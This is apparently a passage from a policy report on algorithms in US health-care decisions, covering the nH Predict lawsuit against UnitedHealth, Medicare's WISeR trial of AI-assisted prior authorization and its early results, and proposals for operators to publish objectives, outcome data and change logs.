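In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its designers wanted it to achieve and whether they meant it to replace doctors' judgement (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company must also identify the members of its AI review board and disclose the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, the firm that runs the tool. It may withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines. Without these, the plaintiffs may not be able to test whether the tool misjudges particular kinds of patient.

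The plaintiffs argue that customers overpaid for their insurance (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). In September the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the "filed-rate doctrine", which generally stops courts from reconsidering prices that a regulator has accepted. Georgetown Law's list of filings up to 18 September 2026 shows no decision on whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected customers. Under a timetable from May, the case was due to be ready for trial in December 2027, but the court has since moved at least one deadline. No court has decided whether an algorithm ended Lokken's care, more than four years after his injury.

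### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom made doctors ask permission before treating a patient. In January 2026 CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) trial, which will run for six years in six states. Six technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

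CMS had a financial reason to review skin substitutes. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that they cost Medicare $10.3 billion in 2024, and that their average price per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years. The trial of AI review excludes emergency care, and CMS says that a licensed clinician, not the AI, must recommend any refusal.

CMS pays the companies in a way that gives them a reason to refuse requests. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* explains that their pay depends on requests that don't lead to a paid claim. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* reports that they can keep up to 25% of the savings, and that CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

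CMS adjusts its payments to WISeR companies for quality, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. But in private Medicare plans, people appeal only about 12% of refusals, and they win more than 80% of those appeals. At the same rates, a WISeR company would lose its payment on only about one refusal in ten.

Early results are mixed. In Texas, the company approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Human review changed many decisions there, but many patients whose requests met the rules had to wait for it. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about problems that included backlogs and questionable patterns of refusals. These letters are public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights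 group, sued for them. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages of records, which includes reports of harm to patients.

The best evidence on the trial's effects comes from Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the trial began. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other treatments by 19.5% in the first six months, relative to what the comparison predicted. Neprash says they can't yet tell whether the missed care was wasteful or necessary. A fall in spending therefore doesn't prove that the trial works, since refusing people at random would also reduce spending.

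In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the notice creating the WISeR trial is a rule that Congress can overturn. A Senate resolution to overturn it was pending in July, according to HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims* (2026).

### What an outsider needs to check a system

The public learned what nH Predict was for only through a lawsuit, and got CMS's letters about WISeR only through another. Patients, researchers and journalists could check a system much sooner if its operator routinely published three things.

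The operator of an allocation system should publish its objective in enough detail for others to compare what the system is for with what it calculates. An American care-management programme was for people with complex health needs, but its algorithm predicted cost. Anyone who saw both facts could have asked whether cost was a good measure of need. The operator should also publish the weights, who approved them, and which groups it expects to lose out.

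Outsiders also need to know, for each disease, how many people the system considered, how many got treatment, how long they waited and how many died. Current American rules require much less. Since March 2026, many insurers have had to publish how often they refuse requests, but KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* explains that they combine all services into one figure and leave out prescription drugs. If an insurer refused 8,000 of 100,000 requests, including all 40 from people with one rare disease, approving those 40 would lower its refusal rate only from 8% to 7.96%.

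Publishing results for very small groups can reveal who the patients are, but an operator shouldn't use privacy to avoid scrutiny. It can combine figures from several years, or give an independent auditor the full records in confidence and publish the auditor's findings.

The third item is a log that gives the date of each change, the reason for it, who approved it and how it was tested. The operator should also record which version ranked each patient. When NHS Blood and Transplant accidentally altered its liver scheme for eight days in 2019, a record like this would have shown which patients to reassess. In Australia, the Ombudsman found that the government had defended its aged-care algorithm by citing trials of earlier versions, a mistake that a public log would have made easy to spot.

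With these records, an outsider can see that a group is losing out, but may still not know why. Attia and colleagues could trace the cancer fault in the UK's liver score because they knew the formula. A company can keep its formula secret and still let an auditor enter data for invented patients and see the results, so commercial secrecy is a poor reason to refuse such a test.
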